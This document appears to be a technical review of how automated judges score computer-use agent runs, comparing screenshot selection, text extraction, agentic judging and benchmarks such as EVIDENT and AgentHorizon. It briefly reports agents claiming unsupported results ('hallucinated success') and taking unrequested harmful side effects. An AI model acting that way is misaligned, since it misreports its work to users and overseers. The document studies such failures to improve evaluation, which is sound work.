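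### Labels that changed after annotators saw the verdict

The Browserbase annotators judged each run twice. They first saw the task, the unscored rubric and the run. Then they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores, and said whether they agreed. The kappa of 0.58 and all other figures for the 106 runs use the labels from the second judgment.

In a single run of the verifier, its kappa with the human labels rose from 0.39 in the first stage to 0.63 in the second. The published accuracy and error rates are enough to reconstruct the counts behind this change:

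| Human labels | Successes, of 106 | Successes the verifier passed | Failures the verifier passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the verdict | 29 | 11 | 4 | 0.39 |
| After seeing the verdict | 17 | 11 | 4 | 0.63 |

The verifier passed the same number of runs in both rows. Agreement rose because the annotators changed a net 12 runs from success to failure. Of the 34 individual judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure, and only one moved away from the verifier's verdict.

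Some of these corrections were clearly right. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, and an annotator passed the run, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car visible in the filtered results. In another run, the agent had found a list of Brooklyn maps but never gave it to the user.

The annotators may also have deferred to a detailed explanation in less clear cases. Rosset and colleagues could have measured this by showing them some deliberately wrong verdicts, but did not. *CUA-Universe* (2026), a set of environments for agents that use both graphical interfaces and command lines, avoided the problem by having three annotators re-score 960 runs without seeing the judge's scores. Of the 480 runs that the judge had accepted, they considered 475 to be full successes.

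The second-stage labels also put the older judges at a disadvantage, because the annotators never saw those judges' reasoning. Rosset and colleagues report no figures for the older judges on the first-stage labels. WebJudge on GPT-5.2 passed about 35 of the 106 runs. Its kappa on the first-stage labels would be about 0.64 if those 35 included all 12 relabelled runs, and about 0.11 if they included none. It is therefore unclear whether the Universal Verifier, with a kappa of 0.39, did better than WebJudge on the first-stage labels, which people gave independently.

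Rosset and colleagues also conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.57 in the first stage and 0.53 in the second. The verifier matches their agreement only in the second stage.

### How much the screenshots explain

In their main results, Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way the verifier scores screenshots. In an appendix on the same experiment, they instead credit the rubric, the two scoring passes and the structured check of the outcome. They also estimate, from the course of development, that good rubric design alone produced about half of the gain in kappa.

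The retest with GPT-5.2 shows that a newer backbone doesn't explain the gain, but it can't measure the effect of each part of the design separately. The other experiments changed the model that wrote or scored the rubric, and none replaced the matrix with another way of choosing frames. Rosset and colleagues also don't break down results by run length, although a better choice of frames should matter most on long runs.

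The development history suggests that other changes mattered a great deal. Early versions rejected runs over minor problems, such as an agent's unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. The designer added a general rule to separate minor problems from critical failures, and rules of this kind greatly increased agreement.

Rosset and colleagues also let an AI agent, Claude Code, improve the finished verifier. Claude Code's most effective change was to pass the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If a run had earned at least 95% of the points, the judge now had to name a specific critical problem to fail it. The choice of screenshots stayed the same.

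In another experiment, Claude Code kept the verifier's code but had to write all the prompts from scratch. Its best version reached a kappa of about 0.55 on the 140 runs, against about 0.7 for the human designer's. The gap must come mostly from the prompts, though these cover scoring frames as well as writing and applying the rubric. Chance also plays a part, since the same prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71 in repeated runs.

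The comparison of the older judges does not show that selecting screenshots helps in general. When both ran on GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge, which receives up to 30 screenshots by default, had a higher kappa than WebJudge, which receives selected ones, on both sets of runs. Dong and colleagues found the reverse on other tasks. The two judges also differ in other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of selection.

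An experiment could measure that effect by keeping the rubric, prompts and backbone fixed and changing only the frames that the verifier receives for its second scoring pass. The verifier could get the best frames for each criterion, the same number of frames from one overall ranking, or every frame. Comparing its scores with labels from annotators who had not seen any judge's verdict would then show whether the matrix improves the result.

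## Turning screenshots into text before judging: EVIDENT and Behavior Judge

The Universal Verifier chooses frames and turns only those into text. Alternatively, a model can describe every frame, and the judge reads the descriptions. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a judge for web agents in *EVIDENT* and compared it with judges that read the screenshots directly. Behavior Judge, a system for desktop agents, writes down what changed at each step and uses these notes to pick the best of several attempts.

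### Shrinking the frames or splitting them up

A judge that receives a long run in one request usually gets shrunken frames, because a model's input is limited. Shrinking loses fine detail, and Wang and colleagues found that a phone judge became less accurate when they cut its screenshots to 1/64 of their pixels. The judge can instead read sharper frames in small groups, but then it never sees an early frame next to a late one. In the invented wrong-month run, a judge that reads eight frames at a time sees the month menu in the second group and the "sent" message in the fourth.

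A text description is much shorter than an image, so an account of the whole run fits in one request. The judge then depends on whatever the describing model wrote down.

### How EVIDENT judges a run

EVIDENT has 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. It tests whether the agent completed the task and whether something it saw along the way supports its answer. One agent had to report what WebMD says about burnout. It answered that WebMD recognizes burnout as a real medical condition, but it had only reached a page of search results such as "Diabetes Burnout", and none of its screens showed that statement.

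For each task, people wrote a list of evidence checks, the facts an agent must have seen to justify an answer. For example, if the user wants IKEA furniture for occasional guests in a tiny apartment, the agent must have seen a product page showing that the item can serve as a bed without dominating the room. The checks don't require a particular product or route through the site.

The judge works in three steps:

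1. **Describe the frames.** A vision-language model writes an entry for each screenshot with its readable text, such as labels, prices and dates. It also lists visual cues that have no text, such as icons, badges, colours and the contents of photos. The prompt forbids it to judge success or compare the screen with the agent's answer.
2. **Map claims to entries.** The model, now working only from text, splits the agent's answer into claims. It links each claim and each evidence check to the entries that might support it, and quotes the relevant words. It must also list claims that have no support.
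3. **Verify.** The model decides whether the answer completes the task, whether the run showed the required evidence, and whether that evidence supports the main claims. It may not use general knowledge, the agent's reasoning or the action log as proof.

The result is one of four labels. "Task Failure" means the answer doesn't complete the task. "Hallucinated Success" means the answer completes the task, but some required evidence never appeared on screen. "Claim-Ungrounded Success" means the evidence appeared, but the answer goes beyond it. Everything else is "True Success". An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash completed 87% of the English tasks, but only 56% of them counted as True Success.

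In one example, a user with no technical experience wanted a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate from Coursera. The agent waited twice on the home page, then recommended Google's certificate and described its curriculum in detail. The home page showed a card for that course, so the first step recorded the title, the provider and the words "Professional Certificate". No entry mentioned beginners, and the run counted as a Hallucinated Success.

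In this example, the judge still wrongly accepted the course title as proof of what the curriculum covers, and Nam and colleagues corrected the error by hand. It didn't affect the label, because the check for beginners had already failed.

### Extracted text against raw screenshots

To test the first step, Nam and colleagues kept the judge model (Qwen3-VL-235B) and the runs fixed and changed only what the judge read. The reference labels came from people, who had sorted 126 runs into the same four outcomes. The paper gives agreement for three ranges of run length but not the number of runs in each. Its percentages fit only groups of 71, 36 and 19 runs, which also makes it possible to calculate the last column:

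| What the judge reads | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps | All 126 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from every frame | 89% | 97% | 89% | 91% |
| Every frame, shrunken | 72% | 64% | 68% | 69% |
| Eight frames at a time, with text from earlier frames | 70% | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| Eight frames at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% | 61% |

The text version matched the human label on 115 runs, and the best image version matched it on 87. That 28-run gap is too large to be chance. In the group of longest runs, though, the counts were 17 and 13 out of 19, so the table is weak evidence of how the methods compare on long runs.

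Run length doesn't explain the gap very well either. The image versions were already 17 to 26 points behind on runs of at most 17 steps, where shrinking the screenshots should do the least harm and three groups of eight frames cover the whole run. Giving the judge text from earlier frames, which should have restored the lost context, helped only on these short runs. Some of the gain from text may come from making the model write down what each frame shows before judging.

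The four labels also make this a different and harder test than judging only success or failure. With extracted text, the judge and the human annotators disagreed about plain task completion on only one of the 126 runs. Nearly all the other disagreements were about what the agent had seen and whether it supported the answer. A written list of screen contents is best suited to checking whether a fact ever appeared on screen. Nam and colleagues don't report how often the image versions were right about completion alone, so the 28-run gap may not carry over to judges that only decide whether the task was done.

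Nam and colleagues were also testing their own pipeline. They clearly adapted the extraction prompt to their tasks, since it includes a rule for misread Korean product names. The later prompts refer to numbered text entries, so the image versions must have used different prompts, which the paper doesn't print. The human annotators applied the pipeline's own criteria, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with one another on these runs. The comparison covers only one judge model.

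### When the gain depends on the backbone

A second test suggests that stronger models may gain little. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRATE, a judge for phone agents. For each step, a model receives the task, the action and the screenshot from before the action, then describes what is relevant on the screen and what the action does. The judge then reads all these descriptions along with the final screenshot.

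They tested it on 62 runs on a real phone, of which 24 had succeeded, and compared it with two reduced versions. One received all the raw screenshots and actions in place of the notes, and the other received only the final screenshot. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall:

| Backbone | Judge's evidence | Accuracy | Successes recognized, of 24 | Failures passed, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
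| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Notes and final frame | 83.9% | 22 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | All frames and actions | 58.1% | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Final frame | 82.2% | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | Notes and final frame | 80.6% | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | All frames and actions | 79.0% | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | Final frame | 77.4% | 11 | 1 |

With raw screenshots, Qwen approved 50 of the 62 runs. The notes cut the number of failed runs it approved from 26 to 8. With GPT-4o, the notes changed the total by one run. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's weaker handling of long inputs.

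Even Qwen's collapse may be partly due to this setup. The same model reached 85.7% with the simple baseline of Wang and colleagues, so it can judge phone runs from images, though the tasks and prompts differed. A developer who sees a judge approve nearly everything could try smaller frames or another prompt before adding a description step.

### Details that the description leaves out

The main risk of converting frames to text is that the description may omit the decisive detail. In one EVIDENT run, an agent recommended a piece of furniture on the website Chairish and mentioned its round tabletop and slim legs. The product photo showed both, and the human annotator labelled the run a True Success. But the text entry for the screenshot, written in the first step, omitted these details, and all three models that Nam and colleagues tried as judges, from Qwen, OpenAI and Google, failed to recognize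 the success.

A judge that reads screenshots might also have overlooked the legs, but in this pipeline the evidence was missing by the time the judge needed it, because the later steps never receive an image. The third step receives only the entries that the second step cited, so it can't use a detail that the extractor recorded but the mapping step didn't connect to a claim.

Such losses can affect judgments of tasks that depend on visual cues. The 126 runs include 42 of each of EVIDENT's three task types. The main judge disagreed with people on 6 of the visual runs, compared with 2 and 3 for the two types that depend mostly on text. In one visual run, the agent had to use photos to choose a family-friendly recreation area. It saw the photos but claimed that they showed a child playing in the sand, which wasn't clear from them. The OpenAI and Google models left the photos out of their descriptions,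 so those judges concluded that the agent hadn't seen the evidence. The Qwen judge wrongly accepted the claim.

One remedy would be to tell the describing model what to look for. EVIDENT's extractor runs before the list of claims exists, so it has no way to pick out a table's legs as important. But a model given the task may invent such details, which is why Pan and colleagues withheld the instruction from their captioner. Yang and colleagues give the model the task and forbid it to add details that would fit the task but aren't visible. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) includes a prompt that shows the model two consecutive screenshots without the task and asks for one sentence about the change. A separate judge then compares these sentences with a list of states the agent had to reach. No test compares descriptions written with and without the task on the same runs.

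### Behavior Judge and its notes on each change

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) use text for a different purpose in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. Their agent attempts the same task several times, and Behavior Judge chooses which attempt to keep. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on another agent, calls the method by its earlier name, Behavior Best-of-N.

For each step, a model receives the screenshot before the action, the action, and a screenshot from three seconds after it. If the agent clicked or dragged, a marker on the first image shows where, and an enlarged crop of the second shows the area around the pointer. The model writes a short account of what changed. This account can reveal that a click on "Save" had no effect, even though the agent continued as if it had worked.

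The accounts of all steps, together with the first and last screenshots, form a narrative of the attempt. The judge receives the narratives of all attempts in one multiple-choice request and returns the number of the best one. Because it only compares attempts, it picks one even if they all failed, so a benchmark can't use its answer as a score.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested Behavior Judge on 361 OSWorld tasks, with ten attempts at each by an agent running on GPT-5. The choice of attempt mattered on 159 tasks, where the checking scripts passed some attempts and failed others. Behavior Judge picked a passing attempt on 78.4% of those tasks.

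For comparison with that figure, an attempt picked at random would have passed on about 62% of the 159 tasks. Across all the tasks, the scripts passed 62.6% of attempts on average, or about 226 tasks, and 69.9% of the attempts that Behavior Judge selected, or about 252 tasks. About 125 of those 252 tasks were among the 159, and every attempt passed on the remaining 127 or so. Subtracting those 127 from 226 leaves about 99 of the 159 tasks on which a random pick would have passed.

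The researchers then inspected the 35 picks that the scripts had rejected. Most were valid solutions that the scripts didn't recognize, and 12 were real errors. Counting the valid solutions as correct raised the accuracy to 92.8%. This review could only raise the figure, because the researchers didn't recheck the picks that the scripts had accepted. The bias is probably small, since Cui and colleagues found no false successes when they checked a later version of the benchmark by hand. But the 92.8% isn't comparable to the 62% for random picks, because the scripts must also have rejected valid attempts that the judge didn't choose.

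### What the narratives add

The researchers also gave the judge other accounts of the same attempts, this time ten per task by an agent running on the weaker GPT-5 Mini:

| What the judge compared | Success rate of its picks |
|---|---|
| No selection (average attempt) | 49.8% |
| A summary of each attempt in three to six sentences | 55.0% |
| Screenshots | 56.0% |
| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
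| An account of each change | 60.2% |

Captions were 0.8 points better than screenshots, or about three tasks out of 361. Descriptions of what changed were 3.4 points better than captions, or about twelve more tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from looking at two consecutive screens together with the action between them, rather than from turning screenshots into text.

The screenshot version was also at a disadvantage because ten attempts had to fit within the model's input limit. The researchers divided 50 frames among the attempts, leaving five evenly spaced frames for a run that could last 100 steps. The narratives' 4.2-point advantage is therefore over a sparse sample of screenshots. The experiment doesn't show how a judge would do with every screenshot of a single attempt.

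Writing the narratives is cheap compared with running the agent. The average cost per task was $0.72 for a single attempt, $0.11 for the narratives and $0.03 for judging ten attempts. A cheaper model can also write the narratives with a modest drop in success rate. An agent using the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-30B had an average success rate of 33.3%. When GPT-5 wrote the narratives and chose among the agent's attempts, the rate was 51.5%. It fell to 49.4% when Qwen wrote the narratives and to 44.7% when Qwen did the choosing, so a stronger model matters more for choosing than for writing.

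### Errors that begin in the narrative

Eight of the 12 real errors came from false statements in the narratives. In one task, the user wanted more vibrant colours in a photo, but an agent set the vibrancy to -17.0, which makes the colours duller. The describing model missed the minus sign and wrote that the vibrancy was 17.0, so the narrative incorrectly described the edit as what the user had requested. The enlarged crop did little to prevent such errors.

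The other four errors involved work the agent did in code, by handing part of a task to a program that edits files directly instead of operating the interface. In one task, the user wanted to hide the spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". In one attempt, the code hid them and the agent confirmed the result. In another, the agent didn't notice that the code had worked and went on to redo the task by hand. The judge preferred the second attempt, whose narrative described many plausible steps, while the successful attempt had left little to describe. A method that records visible changes favours attempts with more of them, even when the shorter one is correct.

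The misread minus sign also shows that describing a change in text requires a visual judgment, and images may work better for that step. In *VisCritic*, Qian (2026) trained a model to decide whether a single action had worked by comparing the screenshots before and after it. Its F1 was 84.6%, compared with 66.2% for a text-based version that used the same language model. The image version was larger because it included a separate vision model, but it still reached 80.3% with a much smaller vision model. Qian trained the system on automatically generated labels and tested single actions rather than whole runs, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from reading a long run as text. It suggests that a judge should be able to return to the original screenshots when a verdict depends on one small detail.

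## Recordings of a hundred steps or more: AgentHorizon

A judge that can go back to the original screenshots still has to pick the right one, and a long desktop recording may contain more than a hundred. *AgentHorizon*, a benchmark Lù and colleagues released in October 2026, uses recordings of that length. Some of the judges they tested received every screenshot in one request, at reduced size. Others started with a list of actions and chose which screenshots to open.

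### Failures made by swapping instructions

Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related tasks and recorded themselves doing both, on Windows, macOS or Linux. The two instructions in a pair differ in a requirement that decides whether the task succeeds. Each recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other, although the annotator did nothing wrong. In the invented example, a recording of someone exporting the February report would become a failed attempt to export the March one.

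After removing pairs whose instructions meant the same thing, Lù and colleagues had 425 pairs, or 850 recordings. Reviewers confirmed all 850 swapped combinations as failures. They kept only 523 of the 850 original combinations as successes, because they couldn't resolve their doubts about the others. The median length of the resulting 1,373 items is 121 steps, the longest has 358, and most tasks involve two applications. Annotation and review took about seven hours per recording.

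The swap makes it hard for a judge to guess the outcome from the general look of a run. Failed agent runs often end in a loop or run out of steps, and a judge can score well by noticing that, but here failed items are as orderly as successful ones. The recordings also contain no agent's reasoning or final answer, so no false claim can mislead the judge. But Lù and colleagues point out that the benchmark lacks loops, crashes and gradual drift, so a judge's score on it may not show how well the judge detects ordinary agent failures. They also did not measure how often independent annotators agreed on the labels.

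AgentHorizon sorts the failures into three kinds. In a critical mistake (273 failures), the agent misses the main objective. In a misunderstanding (339), it gets a detail wrong but does no harm outside the task. In a bad side effect (232), it reaches the goal but also does something harmful or risky that nobody requested. The other six failures have no type.

Three open-weight models judged each item eight times to separate hard items from easy ones. An item went into the hard set if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. The hard set has 528 items, the easy set has 683, and another 162 are reserved for development. About half of the side effects and misunderstandings outside the development set are in the hard set, compared with a fifth of the critical mistakes.

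### A pentagon in place of a triangle

One item is a 115-step recording of someone designing a logo on a Mac with the drawing program Inkscape and the image editor GIMP. The item's instruction specifies a triangular accent, but the person draws a pentagon, presumably because the recording's original instruction specified one.

After that, the person follows the instruction correctly, recolouring the shape and exporting the finished image. A judge that checks whether the logo exists, has the right colours and appears in the exported image will answer yes to all three, because the only mistake is the number of corners on one small element.

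The pentagon still appears in the exported image, so a judge could catch the mistake from a sharp copy. Shrinking the screenshots makes this harder. Lù and colleagues shrank them to a width of 512 pixels for judges that received every frame. At that size, an accent 40 pixels wide on a 1,920-pixel-wide screen is only about 11 pixels wide, so the detail may be lost even though the judge has the right frame.

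*VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on a judge that can also query a live machine, describes a similar case. Every judge in the comparison passed a long desktop recording because the finished export looked right. *VeriCUA*'s own judge found a preview frame in which the text sat at the top instead of the centre.

### Taking inputs away

Lù and colleagues also tested what happens when a judge loses part of its input. The counts below come from their paper:

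| Instruction | Screenshots | Action log | Successes passed | Failures passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Final only | No | 104 of 251 | 118 of 273 | 49.1% |
| Yes | None | Yes | 205 of 251 | 181 of 273 | 57.7% |
| No | All | Yes | 246 of 251 | 273 of 273 | 49.0% |
| No | Final only | No | 215 of 250 | 245 of 271 | 47.8% |
| No | None | Yes | 249 of 251 | 272 of 273 | 49.8% |

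Given only the instruction and the final screenshot, the judge did no better than chance, passing 41% of the successful runs and 43% of the failed ones. Judges given only the last screenshot usually did much better on web and phone tasks, but those tests contained many failures that were easy to see.

The action log helped a little. It contains whatever the person typed, such as a file name, so it can reveal some swaps. But the coordinates of a click don't show which shape the person drew, and the judge still passed two thirds of the failures.

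The three rows without an instruction are controls. Each recording is a success under one instruction and a failure under the other, so it has no correct label without the instruction. The judge passed nearly everything, which is reasonable because all the recordings look complete. These rows confirm that the labels can't be inferred from the recordings alone, but they don't measure how useful the screenshots are.

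Lù and colleagues don't name the model in this table. It is probably Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, because they write elsewhere that it passed 98.9% of the recordings when it had no instruction, close to the 99.0% in the third row. They don't say whether it worked from a single request or with tools. The 251 successes and 273 failures don't match any of the three subsets.

The table has no row in which the judge received the full input, so it can't show how much accuracy the judge lost without the screenshots. In the paper's main comparison, Qwen 3.6 27B scored between 70% and 96% with full input, depending on the subset and the method, but on other sets of items. Lù and colleagues conclude that screenshots matter for the verdict. Those scores make this likely, but measuring the effect would require a full-input test on the same 524 items.

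### Whether length is the problem

*OSReward* gives the clearest numbers on how judges do worse on longer runs. Its judges normally received the last five screenshots. On runs of more than 16 steps, their accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and their false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. The paper's explanation is that five screenshots can't confirm that the agent finished a long task.

Showing the judges more final screenshots did not help, though. Varying the number from one to sixteen moved each judge's accuracy by two or three points in no particular direction. Sixteen frames would cover less than a seventh of the median AgentHorizon recording, so we can't tell from this result what the full history would add. The longer runs may also have had harder tasks.

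Length seems to matter less when all the recordings are long. The median recording has 122 steps in AgentHorizon's hard set and 118 in its easy set. An item's difficulty probably depends more on what the two instructions ask for than on the number of screens.

### Every frame at once, or a few on request

The direct judges received up to 300 screenshots, each shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels, with the action for each step. For models that couldn't take such a long input, Lù and colleagues merged every four consecutive frames into one two-by-two grid. They say they did this for open-weight models, but their results show they also did it for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

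The agentic judges ran inside a harness, a program that lets a model call tools in a loop. Most of the harnesses were coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex. The judge first opened a text file containing the instruction and the sequence of actions, with a link to each step's screenshot. The prompt required the judge to look at at least one screenshot and let it decide whether to look at more.

Eight models worked both ways. The table shows six of them on the hard set, in percent:

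| Model | Direct: balanced accuracy | Successes passed | Failures rejected | Agentic: balanced accuracy | Successes passed | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 | 56.4 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 71.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 | 70.0 | 84.7 | 77.7 | 65.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 | 93.8 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 | 85.9 | 47.2 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 71.1 |
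| Qwen 3.6 35B | 69.5 | 95.2 | 43.9 | 64.6 | 77.1 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 | 63.0 | 57.1 | 46.8 | 61.7 | 31.9 |

Each balanced accuracy has a standard error of about two points. The gain for GPT-5.5 and the losses for Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B are too large to be chance, but Gemini's 0.3-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

With tools, four of the six models (Gemini, both Qwen models and GPT-5.4 mini) became stricter, rejecting more failures but also more successes. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this change. Whether the added strictness helped depended on how lenient each model had been before. Only GPT-5.5 improved on both failures and successes.

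The best direct judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, is only 3.3 points behind the best agentic judge, GPT-5.5. But Qwen wrongly passed about 116 of the 301 failures, while GPT-5.5 with tools passed about 30. GPT-5.5 would therefore be a far safer source of training rewards, though Qwen would be better for finding successful demonstrations without missing many.

### How many screenshots the agentic judges opened

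The next table gives averages for each recording, over all 1,373 items. Input tokens are the units in which providers bill text and images.

| Agentic judge | Screenshots opened | Tool calls | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.9 | 18.6 | 514,000 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.2 | 24.2 | 1,393,000 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 554,000 | $0.66 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.0 | 8.1 | 243,000 | Self-hosted |
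| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 2.3 | 102,000 | Self-hosted |

GPT-5.5 opened about a tenth of the frames in a typical recording but still used half a million input tokens, probably because a harness resends the growing conversation with every tool call. At $0.40 per recording, judging the whole benchmark cost about $550. Lù and colleagues give no token counts or costs for the direct judges, so it is unclear which method is cheaper.

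Gemma 4 31B opened only the one screenshot the prompt required and judged almost entirely from the action log. Its balanced accuracy on the hard set was 46.8%, no better than guessing. Across the ten agentic judges, those that opened more screenshots tended to score higher, though that may only mean that stronger models look more carefully. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened more screenshots than Opus 4.7 but scored 52.2%, against 76.0% for Opus.

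Giving a judge more frames also can't correct wrong criteria for success. In one item, the person finished a project-management task in Trello but posted the update to the wrong Slack channel, a company-wide one. Opus 4.7 passed the recording and GPT-5.5 rejected it. In another item, Opus rejected a successful recording because it judged a copy of a software project to be in the wrong folder.

The benchmark also records whether a judge that rejects a failed run correctly identifies the type of failure. GPT-5.5 did so for 24% of side effects, and no other agentic judge did so for more than 12%. Lù and colleagues interpret such figures as a sign that judges miss harmful extra actions. These figures alone can't show that, because the misses include cases where a judge rejected the recording but chose the wrong category.

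### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the tools

At least three things changed when GPT-5.5 moved from the direct to the agentic setup. It could open screenshots from the original files instead of copies 512 pixels wide, though a harness may still resize them. It chose a dozen frames instead of receiving all of them. It also worked inside Codex, which has its own instructions and way of managing a long conversation, and could reason between looks at the screenshots. The 12.3-point gain could come from any of these changes, and Lù and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate their effects.

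The harness alone can make a large difference to a judge's score. With the same prompt and items, GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% in Codex and 77.2% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands, another open-source harness. That 20-point gap between Qwen's best and worst harness is larger than what any model gained or lost by switching between direct and agentic judging. Qwen scored higher as a direct judge, at 77.6%, than in any of the three harnesses.

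The hard set could also slightly favour direct judges. The three models that defined it were working as agentic judges, so it contains items on which agentic judging by open-weight models tends to fail. This doesn't explain Qwen's result, since Qwen also did better as a direct judge on the easy set, scoring 96.0% against 93.6% as an agentic judge.

Two tests would separate the causes. One would give an agentic judge the same shrunken frames the direct judge received. The other would send, at full size and in a single request, the frames GPT-5.5 had opened in Codex. If the judge scored near 81% on that request, the gain would come from having a few sharp frames and not from the tools themselves.

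### Labelling every step in one request: OSWorld-Pro

A direct judge can work from larger frames. In *OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark that NVIDIA researchers released in September 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent whole recordings of desktop agents to a judge and asked it to label every step.

The benchmark has 305 tasks, each divided into subgoals (9.2 on average) that the agent must reach in order. For example, the subgoals for adding a closing slide to a presentation are to open the file, create a slide at the end, change its title and save the result under a new name. At each step, the judge identifies the subgoal the agent is working on. It then decides whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step advances it and whether the step completes it.

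Wang and colleagues tried three designs:

1. **One request for each step and subgoal.** With an average of 55 steps, this takes about 500 requests per run just to find out which subgoal each step was aimed at.
2. **One request for each step, with memory.** The judge also received a list of the subgoals that earlier steps had targeted. This needs far fewer requests, but they have to run one after another, so it is slow.
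3. **One request for the whole run.** The judge received the agent's reasoning, the action and the screenshot for every step, in order.

AgentHorizon settled on the last design because it saved requests and time, and because the judge with memory was mostly reusing information from its earlier requests. The paper reports no accuracy for the first two designs, so the choice doesn't show that a judge labels steps more accurately when it sees the whole run.

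AgentHorizon drew each action on its screenshot before judging, so the judge could see what each click hit without a separate model to name the button.

Requests reached hundreds of screenshots and 500 megabytes of data. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them. Claude, Gemini and open-weight models returned errors about request size, image count or input length. An average run used about 145,000 input tokens, or 2,600 per step including text, so the frames were probably much sharper than AgentHorizon's.

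The table compares the largest model, GPT-5.6-Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, with a human reviewer who labelled the same steps independently. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" answers:

| Question about each step | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
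| Does the step advance it? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete it? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was good at recognizing finished work but poor at recognizing when the agent was blocked. People marked the subgoal as infeasible at 15.3% of steps, while GPT-5.6-Sol did so at 5.1%. Without reasoning, the same model did so at 9.7%.

GPT-5.6-Sol's final answers on whether the agent had completed each subgoal were right 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the reviewer. That is much higher than any score on AgentHorizon's hard set, but this test is easier. The agents completed 65% of the subgoals and never attempted another 23%, which is usually obvious from the recording. They partly completed only 8%, the kind of subgoal a judge is most likely to get wrong.

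Every judge in this experiment received the same evidence, so the differences between them come from model size and reasoning effort. GPT-5.6-Sol cost about $0.82 per run, while the smallest model, GPT-5.6-Luna, cost about $0.05 and judged 91.2% of the subgoals correctly. Turning reasoning off lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy from 94.1% to 83.8%, so access to the whole run was not enough by itself to reach the higher figure.

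Wang and colleagues then used GPT-5.6-Sol to score 14 agents, which could take up to 250 steps per task. They had checked the judge against people only on runs of at most 149 steps. One agent, MiniMax M3, averaged 201 steps, so part of the benchmark's ranking depends on the judge working well on longer runs than it was tested on.

### Searching a recording for a reward: SeekJudge

Training an agent requires thousands of verdicts, so using half a million tokens per recording or sending 500-megabyte requests is impractical. Wan and colleagues designed SeekJudge, released in July 2026, to supply rewards more efficiently. It starts from a text timeline of screen changes and clicked elements, which one part of the system writes for each run.

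The Seek agent reads the timeline and gives a verdict if that is enough to decide. Otherwise it picks one screenshot and writes a question about it. The Analyze agent sees only that question and that image, and sends back a short answer. This loop can run for up to eight rounds. For the pentagon, the Seek agent could notice that a shape appeared on the canvas, pick that frame and ask how many corners the shape has.

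No part of the system reads more than two screenshots at a time, which keeps the input short and avoids having to either shrink the frames or crowd them together. Nam and colleagues turned screenshots into text because they faced that choice. For a run with 52 screenshots, SeekJudge's largest request is about 12,000 tokens, compared with 80,000 for CUAJudge, an earlier judge that reads its selected screenshots together. By extrapolation, CUAJudge would reach 128,000 tokens at about 90 screenshots and SeekJudge at about 700.

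Wan and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters to play every part in the system. According to the model card for ZJUSCL's *SeekJudge-9B*, the released version, it takes a goal, screenshots and actions, and returns a verdict and a quality label for each step. They compared it with other judges on their benchmark of 278 hard-to-judge runs. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy figures, which imply 145 successes and 133 failures:

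| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Failures passed, of 133 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.3% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 30 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 87.2% | 70.3% | 77.9% | 15 | 80% |
| SeekJudge, two large models | 64.0% | 90.3% | 74.9% | 74 | 67% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 68.6% | 80.8% | 74.2% | 54 | 70% |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 78.6% | 60.7% | 68.5% | 24 | 71% |

F1 is a lenient measure here, because a judge that passed every run would score 68.6%. On balanced accuracy, SeekJudge-9B and CUAJudge are about equal, and GPT-5.5 in Codex is well ahead of both. Its error rates are almost the same as on AgentHorizon's hard set, where it passed 72% of the successes and 10% of the failures.

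For the benchmark, Wan and colleagues kept runs that SeekJudge's own teacher models were unsure about, which puts SeekJudge at a disadvantage in this comparison. They also used the Codex judge to look for suspicious labels, and two annotators changed 12 of the labels it flagged, which may help Codex. On AgentRewardBench, whose runs they did not select, SeekJudge-9B recognized 79% of the successes and CUAJudge 54%, at nearly the same precision.

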